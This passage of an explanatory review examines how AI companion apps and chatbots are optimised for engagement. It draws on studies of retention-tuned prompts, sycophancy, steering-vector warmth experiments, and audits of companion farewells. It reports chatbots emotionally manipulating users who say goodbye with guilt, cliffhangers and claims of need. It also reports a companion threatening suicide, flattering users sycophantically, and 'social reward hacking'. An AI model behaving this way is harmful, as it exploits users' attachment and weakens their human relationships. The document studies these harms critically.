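A company can also optimize for retention without retraining the model. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slingshot AI did this for its mental health chatbot, Ash, by rewriting the chatbot's written instructions. AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed new instructions, clinical experts reviewed them, and the company tested them on users for about two days. The winning version was usually the one that brought the most people back the next day. Over eight rounds, next-day retention rose by an estimated 13.2%, with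 a plausible range of 4.4% to 22.7%. This estimate accounts for how choosing the best of several noisy results exaggerates the winner's advantage. Multiplying the measured gains without that correction gives 29.4%.

Ash ended up with instructions not to push for intimacy. It should let the user decide how deep a conversation goes, give practical help with practical problems, and drop a topic when asked. So optimizing for return visits doesn't necessarily produce a clingy chatbot. But Slingshot had safeguards that a less careful company might not have. In the fourth round, a separate check excluded a candidate that had acceptable retention but gave sycophantic replies 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the existing version.

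Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a target by pointing out that people who used Ash more had larger improvements in depression symptoms. This is a correlation, and people may keep using an app because they are getting better. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that retention is a convenient substitute for outcomes that take too long to measure.

Engagement can also mean how users react during a conversation, rather than how long they stay or how often they return. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) proposes training models to give replies that draw stronger reactions, but it judges those reactions by the purpose of the conversation, such as emotional support.

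It is unknown whether most companies optimize their relational agents for engagement, and Nie and colleagues call the development of conversational models largely opaque. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a form of engagement, so ChatGPT is not wholly free of engagement goals, but tracking return visits doesn't necessarily mean training the model to increase them.

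### What companies charge for

A company can encourage attachment through its features and prices, whatever its model is trained to optimize. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports that the companion apps Replika and Kindroid charge for things like better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content. Character.AI is free, but subscribers get memory features, faster responses and chats without ads. Eom and colleagues argue that these companies are really selling continuity, since users have to keep paying to keep the relationship as it is.

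Unlike a company that sells advertising in a feed, a company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing from an extra hour of conversation and has to pay for the computing power. Chai found that generating sixteen candidate replies rather than four would lengthen conversations by another 13.6%, but kept to four because of the cost and the delay. A subscription company should therefore care more about whether users renew than about how long they talk, and its ideal customers might be people who chat for only ten minutes a day but are too attached to cancel.

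It is hard to say when such a feature becomes exploitative. Many people want a companion that remembers them, and memory costs money to provide. Raedler, Swaroop and Pan, in *AI Companions Are Not The Solution To Loneliness*, argue that many of the harms result from design choices and can be foreseen and prevented. If so, a company could prevent some of them and keep the product, but it may lose revenue. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has described a companion that is always there and never criticizes, and asked "how can you not fall in love with that?"

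### The feedback loop, step by step

Li and colleagues divide the loop that feeds and conversations have in common into five steps:

| Step | On a feed | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Clicks, follows, reactions, viewing time | Requests, corrections, disclosures, return visits |
| Inference | Estimates of interests and likely engagement | Interpretation of goals, beliefs and circumstances |
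| Personalization | Selecting and ranking available posts | Tailoring explanations, questions and advice |
| Influence | Exposure, feedback from other people, visible group norms | Reassurance, recommendations, responsive dialogue |
| Updating | New ranking signals and the user's next choices | New context or memories and the user's next request |

In the student's case, the video app had to infer her interest in exams from what she watched. She told the companion app about the exam and her father's likely reaction, so its next message could address both. If she objected that Theo didn't understand her father, the next reply could answer that objection. Her feed could do so only if someone had already made a video that answered it.

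Their suspicion that the loop is tighter in conversation rests on four features:

- **Generation:** the system can rewrite the message itself, with a new emphasis or a new reason.
- **Inference from meaning:** people explain what they fear and why they rejected a suggestion, so the system has less to guess from behavior.
- **Memory:** information from one session can shape the next, including any mistaken assumption.
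- **Use across many domains:** an assistant that helps with homework, shopping and family arguments could carry what it inferred in one of them into the others.

Outsiders may also find it harder to notice a problem, because a reviewer who reads one reply doesn't see the history behind it.

Nobody has tested this yet. The four features are real, but a tighter loop could also make an agent more helpful, as when a user corrects a misunderstanding and gets better advice. The published chatbot systems also seem to have a looser loop than a feed in one respect. A feed's predictions draw on each user's past behavior, but Chai's reward model was trained on data from all users together to predict what tends to keep people talking, and its input was only the last 256 tokens of a conversation, about 200 words. Its predictions reflected the individual user only through what she had just written. A company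 could combine the two approaches by training a reward model on each user's history, which would be closer to feed ranking.

### When the relationship changes what the user wants

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that, in a long relationship, an AI system influences both what a person wants and how she judges whether she is getting it. This challenges the assumption in most of this discussion that users have preferences which a product serves well or badly. It also complicates "alignment", the problem of making AI systems act on human goals, because researchers have often treated those goals as stable and as existing before anyone talks to the system. "Socioaffective alignment" means aligning a system while taking into account how it and the user influence each other.

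The model by Kleinberg and his co-authors can illustrate the difficulty, although it wasn't designed for this. In that model, a session's net benefit depends on *W*, the value of spending the same time elsewhere. In the earlier example, a person views six items and gains 1.5 overall, with *W* = 1. If months with a companion led her to neglect her friends and *W* fell to 0.5, the same session would have a net benefit of 4.5. The product would seem three times as good for her, even though it hadn't improved. She might sincerely say that she prefers it to anything else she could be doing.

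Kirk and colleagues call one form of this problem "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well on an objective in a way its designers didn't intend, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so it can clean up more mess. Social reward hacking uses social cues to shape a person's preferences or perceptions in ways that serve a short-term objective, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of her long-term well-being. One simulation by Williams's team comes close to this. Users who were unsure about a harmful choice gave better ratings later if they had made that choice and enjoyed it, and the trained model became much more likely to steer them toward it.

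Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that feeds can change preferences too. But they expect a system to have more influence when people feel emotionally close to it, partly because people are more willing to take advice from those they are close to. They draw this by analogy from human relationships and call for studies of real interactions to test it.

Human friends also change what we want, and we don't usually call that a harm. An AI companion that got a shy person interested in a climbing club would have changed her preferences for the better, at least by her own later judgment. Kirk and colleagues accept that legitimate change is difficult to distinguish from undue influence. They suggest asking whether the relationship supports a person's competence, autonomy and connections with other people, which gives researchers something to measure besides satisfaction with the product.

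### Products that combine the two

Some products already combine feeds and relational agents. Meta's AI characters are available inside Instagram, and Snapchat placed its chatbot, My AI, among users' contacts (Figueroa, 2026, *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*). Character.AI did the reverse in August 2025 by adding a scrolling feed of posts that users make with its characters.

Data can also move between chatbots and feeds. In October 2025 Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize posts and ads on its apps in most countries. It said it wouldn't use conversations about topics such as religion, health or politics to target ads. Under such a policy, what a person tells a chatbot can change her feed, which may then give her new things to discuss with the chatbot. An experiment on either product alone wouldn't measure how each affects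 the other.

General-purpose assistants have also begun to adopt the business model of feeds, advertising. ChatGPT's first ads appeared in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them by late October and puts the number of countries with ads at 89, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts it at 83. The early ads were text in a labeled section beneath the chat. In October OpenAI announced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers don't see ads, and OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

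Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that the ad system uses a custom language model to infer what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and that advertisers bid for the space in auctions. This is the kind of inference from meaning that Li and colleagues describe, used here for a commercial purpose.

Figueroa, a legal scholar at Durham University, wants the law to prohibit undisclosed promotion in conversations that people experience as personal. If Theo recommended a brand of tea to calm the student's nerves, she would probably take it as a friend's suggestion and might not think to ask whether anyone had paid for it. One such recommendation would do little economic damage, but Figueroa argues that the damage across millions of conversations could be large, and that people would lose a kind of conversation they could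 trust. OpenAI's labeled ads avoid the disclosure problem, but they could still appear beside a conversation in which someone is confiding, so they don't fully meet Figueroa's demand to keep commercial and personal exchanges apart.

Ads also help pay for a free version, but they weaken the argument that an assistant's maker gains nothing from longer conversations, because more turns can mean more chances to show an ad. For now the sums are small. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year in August 2026, with more than a billion weekly users. That is at most about a dollar per user per year.

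## What does reciprocity change?

Suppose the student tells Theo that she dreads getting her results. Theo agrees that the exam was unfair, mentions that he once failed a driving test and hid the letter for a week, and adds that he hates the evenings when she doesn't write. The first remark depends on what she has just typed, the second is a disclosure in exchange for hers, and the third presents Theo as needing her. Close relationships between people usually have responsive replies, exchanged self-disclosure and mutual need.

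A feed's ranking software offers none of them, since it only chooses among posts that weren't addressed to her. Other people can still supply all three through a feed. A stranger may answer her comment, a friend may respond to her bad news with some of his own, and a cousin who posts that he is lonely may want a call. Platforms benefit from this. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites research finding that platforms encourage people to put emotional effort into friends and family through likes, shares and messages. But another person receives that effort, and friends also go to bed, lose interest and disagree.

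Software pretended to need things from users long before it could hold a conversation. Some websites label the "no" button with a line meant to make people feel bad about clicking it, and characters in some children's apps pressure the child to do things. Chen and Hiniker group these with much of what AI companions do, under the name "relationship-based deceptive patterns." These are interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that people act in the product's interest rather than their own. Unlike a scripted button, which makes the same appeal to everyone, a companion can fit its appeal to what the user just said.

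### Disclosures with no past behind them

People tend to respond to personal disclosures with their own, even when they are talking to software. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people revealed more about themselves, and were more satisfied, when a chatbot "revealed" something about itself than when it disclosed nothing. The benefits depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure was relevant and appropriate.

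An AI companion has no past to disclose, so the model makes one up. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared chat excerpts. One autistic participant said his companion claimed to have grown up autistic in an unsympathetic family. He found this so helpful that he thought it was worth the $40 he paid. Another participant sent her companion a photo while traveling alone. It recommended a real restaurant nearby and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She felt less lonely even though she knew the story was invented.

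Neither user seems to regret these moments, so it would be odd to call them harmful in themselves. But the exchange is lopsided, because an agent's invented disclosure can lead a user to reveal something real, which the company may then store. The stranger in the student's video feed had presumably failed a real exam, and he learned nothing about her when she watched his video twice.

### Two reasons to stay

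De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, offers the most developed account of how an AI companion's apparent need might affect users. He starts from attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. In this theory, an attachment system moves a distressed person to seek comfort from someone reliable, and a caregiving system moves people to comfort someone who seems distressed or vulnerable.

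De Freitas argues that AI companions engage both users' need for comfort and their impulse to give care. A user who leaves loses a source of comfort and also abandons something that appears to need her, which he calls a "double whammy". He adds that caregiving capture, which depends on this apparent need, could pull users away from their friends, because people who care for a companion may have less care to give to others. Most accounts overlook this and focus on the worry that a companion satisfies the wish for company or offers an escape from unpredictable people. He suspects that older people who have lost family or pets are especially vulnerable, along with adolescents.

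His comparison with other things people get attached to explains why he calls companions "hyper" attachment objects. In this version, "yes" includes features that are present only partly or inconsistently:

| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | People | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the individual | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Seems to understand feelings | | | | yes | yes |
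| Available on demand | yes | | yes | | yes |
| Seems to have an inner life | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Affirms the person's feelings | | | | yes | yes |
| Unlikely to judge | | | yes | | yes |
| Prompts people to give care | | | yes | yes | yes |

These are De Freitas's judgments about typical cases, not measurements. Some are debatable, since many people are slow to judge and a companion behind a paywall isn't fully available. A feed's recommender system would probably meet only the availability criterion.

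The column for pets raises a difficulty because a dog that whines at the door also makes leaving harder, yet people don't usually think the dog is exploiting its owner. One difference is that the dog benefits from the attention. If the software feels nothing, reassuring Theo benefits at most the user, who may enjoy being needed. Another difference is that no company can adjust the dog's whining to sell subscriptions.

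Toys have prompted people to care for software since at least 1996, when the Tamagotchi, a digital creature that died if neglected, appeared. Karpas (2026) points out in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that owners looked after it even though they knew it wasn't alive. Knox and colleagues note that some well-raised Tamagotchis found a partner and left instead of dying, and suggest that a similar ending could spare users of AI companions some distress.

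Some users feel responsible for their AI companions. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a woman who told her chatbot she felt guilty about spending too little time with it. *Digital Companionship* found users who felt obliged to protect their AI's "memories". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to be by teenagers. One poster felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the poster knew it wasn't real.

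Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that often asked for care. One kept asking whether its user really loved it, even though she repeatedly swore that she did. When another user typed that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A third companion threatened to kill itself when its user tried to end the relationship.

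Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to" hold on to their users, but interviews and chat excerpts can't establish what a company intended. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a possessive character from a book the participant hadn't read. The company is still responsible for hosting it, but may not have intended that behavior. The commercial motive is easier to see in the case of a participant whose AI boyfriend would block her after an argument. Making up with him used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. The study can't show how common any of this is, because it had only 16 participants, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships.

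De Freitas makes two predictions that would test his account:

- If an experiment strengthens users' attachment to a companion, for example through personalization or repeated conversations, then appeals to its needs should become better at keeping them there.
- Feeling responsible for the companion should help explain why some users replace human contact with it, even after accounting for how much comfort they seek from it.

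Both are untested. A questionnaire in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) could help test the second, since it covers whether people feel guilty after a while without the AI and whether they try to calm its negative feelings. But lonely people might both feel more responsible for a chatbot and see less of their friends, so a correlation wouldn't show that one causes the other. A better test would randomly assign people companions that differ only in whether they express needs, then measure how much time and care people give to others.

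### What happens when users say goodbye

Unlike feed users, chatbot users sometimes say goodbye, which gives the software a chance to respond before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found explicit farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

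They then tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. Across the five commercial apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. A companion doesn't have to behave this way, since the sixth app, Flourish, a well-being app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

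Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its developers had openly trained an earlier model to prolong conversations. Training for engagement may not lead to clingy goodbyes, or later changes may have removed them.

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a bot called Jessie for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. The table combines the results with how often each tactic appeared among the manipulative replies in the audit:

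| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | n/a | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 15.5% | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 | 1.6 |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protest that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 | 1.0 |
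| Claim to exist only for the user and need her | 21.1% | 42 | 0.9 |

Another 3.2% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiment didn't test. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that engagement rose up to 14-fold, a large multiple mostly because the starting point was so low. People sent about one message for every four participants after a neutral farewell, and three or four each after the most effective tactic. The neutral farewell also closes the conversation, while a hint that there is more to say practically requires the listener to ask what it is.

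Participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt after Jessie's reply, and how much they had wanted to continue for enjoyment. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. For all five tactics, anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words, but not why they stayed longer, probably because they objected in short replies. Guilt and enjoyment did not help explain any of these effects. In a sample of participants who wrote back, 43% were polite and three quarters repeated that they were leaving. One person, told that the chatbot existed solely for its user, replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

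The most effective tactic was a cliffhanger, which has little to do with a relationship. Karpas compares it to infinite scroll, which also keeps people going to find out what comes next. In Kleinberg's terms, the cliffhanger made the conversation more moreish without making it more valuable. Of the five tactics, the claim to need the user is the closest to caregiving capture, and it had the smallest effect. It appeared in about 8% of all farewells on the five commercial apps, less often than the headline figure might suggest.

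This counts against a strong version of the theory, in which a show of need can hold almost anyone. It is weaker evidence against De Freitas's own version, in which the effect grows with attachment, because nobody is very attached to Jessie after fifteen minutes. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the cliffhanger worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. But it didn't test the appeal to need, and fifteen minutes is too short to show how a relationship changes the effect. The most useful test of caregiving capture would study people who have had the same companion for months.

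Some of the tactics may also drive users away. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app and showed them one of its farewells. Intention to quit the app averaged 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the app claimed to need the user, and 74 after it pretended to grab the user. People who saw either of the last two farewells were also more likely to say they would warn others about the app. The cliffhanger and the protest about leaving too soon had no significant effect on either outcome. Participants were reporting intentions about a fictional app, and a line that repelled them might flatter someone already attached to a companion.

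If the results hold for real users, a company that tests its replies on retention can be expected to drop the pleading and keep the cliffhangers. Karpas quotes De Freitas calling the tactics that people don't notice "particularly pernicious" for this reason. A legal ban on manipulative farewells could miss these tactics if it covered only guilt and pleading. The results also make it puzzling that the apps produced so many needy farewells. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these farewells come from instructions, from training, or from the fiction and role-play that models learn from. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of AI assistants, counts cliffhangers and guilt about the user's absence as the same kind of failing, an "engagement hook". Scoring them separately would be better for predicting harm, since they seem to work through different emotions.

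### Understanding without effort

An agent might affect a user's other relationships just by answering in a way that makes her feel understood, even if it never seems needy. A feed can flatter her by showing posts she agrees with, but it can't tell her that she was right about a particular decision, such as skipping her sister's wedding.

AI models often give that kind of reassurance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models of the time on Reddit posts by people who other users thought had behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to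 repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A separate experiment with hypothetical conflicts found much larger effects (62% and 28%). But the non-sycophantic replies in that experiment told people they were wrong, so its results can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of missing criticism.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by comparing sycophantic AI with a neutral version that neither agreed nor disagreed. Its five studies had 3,075 participants. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations (*d*).

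In the first study, 228 people said what they wanted when discussing a personal problem. They cared much more about getting emotional support and recognition from people close to them than from AI, but valued information from both roughly equally. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot. The sycophantic version scored about the same as the neutral one on information, but higher on emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and recognition (*d* = 0.73), which people in the first study had wanted more from those close to them.

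In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in, then discussed their problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). The study measured only expectations after a single conversation, so it doesn't show whether talking to that person was actually harder, or whether they talked at all.

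The fourth study is the most important, because it ran for three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot groups had twelve conversations about personal matters, with prompts that featured questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20), but spent no less time with other people (*d* = −0.03). By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family.

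In the fifth study, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop in satisfaction to a change in the standard of comparison. To be understood by a friend, a person has to find the time, explain the background, risk embarrassment, and listen in return when the friend has a bad day. If an agent makes her feel understood every time without any of this, the friend may begin to seem inadequate.

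Their data fit this account fairly well. People in the sycophantic group didn't feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group. But the gap between how understood they felt by people and by the chatbot was narrower, at 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. This doesn't prove the mechanism, because the experiment randomized the chatbot and not the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that sycophantic AI turns users against the people they have conflicts with. In an extra study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more than a neutral one did.

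Social comparison on a feed makes people think less of themselves, but a student who compares her friends with Theo, an AI companion, may think less of her friends because they are less attentive. Both comparisons are unfair, since people choose which photos to post and Theo has no bad days except fictional ones.

Expecting more of a partner after using a companion AI isn't always harmful. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which draws on the same 16 people as Chen and Hiniker's study, one woman realized from talking to a chatbot that her ex-boyfriend had never listened to her, and now wants a partner who does. Another participant would like a partner to be "a little more obedient", because the companion he created accepts him unconditionally. He admits this isn't realistic. A third found that constant reassurance had made it harder for her to comfort other people, though she also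 said she had become more patient. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) found that users tended to compare real partners with their idealized AI, but one reported that their relationship with a real partner improved after the AI relieved some stress.

### The benefit of feeling heard

One objection is that feeling understood is good for people. In De Freitas's earlier experiments, it was the main reason talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness. Participants in the three-week trial also felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the others. If responsiveness is what helps lonely people, a company that removed it to protect their friendships could do more harm than good, especially to those with few friends.

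But a chatbot can be responsive without being sycophantic. It can follow what someone says, remember that they mentioned their father's temper three messages ago, and ask a good question without agreeing that the father is a monster. Even the neutral group in Ibrahim's trial felt slightly more understood by its chatbot as the weeks went on. The sycophantic group felt more understood than the neutral group, so there may be a trade-off, but the trial found no lasting benefit. The sycophantic group's emotional well-being was no better than the neutral group's.

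It is harder to judge how much a difference of 0.20 standard deviations matters. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person in the sycophantic group was about as satisfied as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. Few people would notice such a change in themselves. The difference is over three times the effect of leaving Facebook for six weeks, but the two studies measured different outcomes. Ibrahim's result also compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, so it doesn't establish that a sycophantic chatbot is worse for social satisfaction than no chatbot.

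Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, which the researchers had planned to examine but not as a main outcome. They found no significant difference on two of the main outcomes, feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility. The social satisfaction result needs replication before anyone relies heavily on it.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small individual effects can have large consequences across hundreds of millions of users. The arithmetic is right if the effect is real and people outside the study use chatbots in a similar way. Participants had to discuss situations where uncritical support is most likely to be a mistake, so ordinary use might have a smaller effect. A large total across many people also doesn't mean that anyone's friendships are breaking down, or that each person's loss will grow over time. After three weeks, participants were seeing their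 friends as much as before. If they enjoy it less, they might eventually see them less, but finding out would take a longer trial.

The effect could also be larger with commercial companions. The chatbots in this trial kept no memory between conversations and had no character designed to win users' affection. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, varied how strongly an AI encouraged users to bond with it.

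## What does emotional expression change?

The stranger in the student's video feed was upset about his own exam, whether or not she watched, while Theo's supposed worry in her companion app was about her. Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of varying how much of this kind of warmth an AI model expresses, along with several other behaviors that encourage users to bond with it.

### Turning warmth up and down

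The experiment needed a way to make one model more or less relationship-seeking in small steps. Kirk and colleagues did this to Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, with a "steering vector". As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

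The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted it until adding it made the model more likely to write relationship-seeking replies and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding ones more likely. The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the vector is applied, and negative values subtract it. The trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At −1 the model is cold and formal, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at 1 it is at its most sociable.

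Written instructions can also make a model warmer, but users can undo this by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this halfway through a conversation, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and still coherent.

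In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and 1,820 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths for four weeks of short weekday conversations. They also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics, such as health and relationships, and the other half to debate UK policy. In a separate random split, half had a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the other half had one that started afresh each day.

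In a second trial, 1,506 people had one session and a follow-up about a month later. People weren't randomly assigned between the two trials, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys.

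Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after each conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was "separation distress", or how sad people felt each week that their conversations had finished. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones:

| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Warmer minus colder versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
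| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI for advice and problems | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

The comparison doesn't include the ordinary model, so some of the difference could come from people disliking the cold versions. These figures therefore probably overstate the effect of making an ordinary chatbot warmer.

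The warmer versions' lead in engagingness shrank over the month, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like a more formal AI.

Sadness at parting instead rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and a little faster with the warmer ones, though that difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model for good. Over the same period people felt less understood by the AI, and this decline was also faster with the warmer versions. This pattern differs from healthy human relationships, in which, Kirk and colleagues note, early excitement also fades but attachment deepens and brings benefits.

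Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting. Everyone used the app on the same schedule, so nobody could show that they wanted it more by opening it more often. Some people may also have been sad to lose a paid daily routine, since 93% said they enjoyed the study. This could help explain the rise over time, but not the six-point difference between versions, because everyone was paid on the same terms.

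More warmth didn't always produce more attachment. Engagement and attachment both peaked at a strength of 0.5, and people liked the model less at full strength. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Displays of emotion or claims of lived experience may put people off when they exceed what people expect from a machine. The strength that pleases users most is also about the strength that produces the most attachment, so a company that tuned its model only to be engaging could end up near the peak for attachment without intending to.

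The topic of conversation affected some outcomes far more than warmth did. Discussing emotional topics instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points and comfort with self-disclosure by 6.7, and both gaps grew over the month. People noticed when the AI had memory, rating how well it seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. But memory didn't change how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI, and it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

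### Saying goodbye and wanting more

On the last day, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, but 44% of participants chose to do it.

Some of this must be politeness, which people often extend to machines. But those who said goodbye reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (66 versus 36 out of 100). The odds of a goodbye were also twice as high as in the single-session trial, where the implied rate was roughly 28%.

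Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one, so the warmer and colder versions didn't differ significantly overall. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps they had hoped for some warmth at the end and got another formal reply.

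People also became more interested in AI companionship in general. Using a warmer version raised their stated likelihood of seeking it in future by 5.8 points, and discussing emotional topics raised it by 7.5. A single session had no detectable effect on this likelihood a month later. However, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that a much briefer exposure shifted preferences immediately. Participants chose a human or an AI listener, then spent five minutes texting about an emotional experience with a partner who might not be the kind they had chosen. AI support changed preferences even among people who had chosen a human.

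These results fit the earlier argument that a relationship with an AI can change what its user wants. But they concern intentions, and neither study shows that people went on to use companions more. More demand also isn't harmful if the product is good for people.

### Little effect on health

To test whether warmth was good for participants, Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into two scores. The emotional health score mainly covered depression, anxiety and well-being, and the social health score covered loneliness and social connection. After a month, the difference between warmer and colder versions of the AI was 0.00 SD for emotional health (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow ranges make a large average benefit or harm from warmth unlikely over that period. This comparison doesn't show whether either kind of AI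 is better than none.

The warmer versions improved people's mood just after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the colder ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who debated policy. This gap seems to have arisen because debating policy improved emotional health, not because emotional conversations worsened it. Compared with the single-session trial, emotional health was 0.09 SD better among people who debated policy and no different among those who talked about their feelings. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed a benefit they could have gained from other conversations, though this depends on the weaker comparison between trials. Under Knox and colleagues' definition of harm, a missed benefit could still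 count as a harm if the fair comparison is with an AI that steers people toward more useful conversations.

### One additional person in 23

Averages can hide people who react badly, so the researchers also looked at individual trends. They classified each participant by whether liking and wanting went up or down over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
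| **Liking fell** | 23.0% (the "dependency" profile) | 18.1% |

The warmer versions put more people into the dependency profile. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a "number needed to harm", which medical researchers use for side effects:

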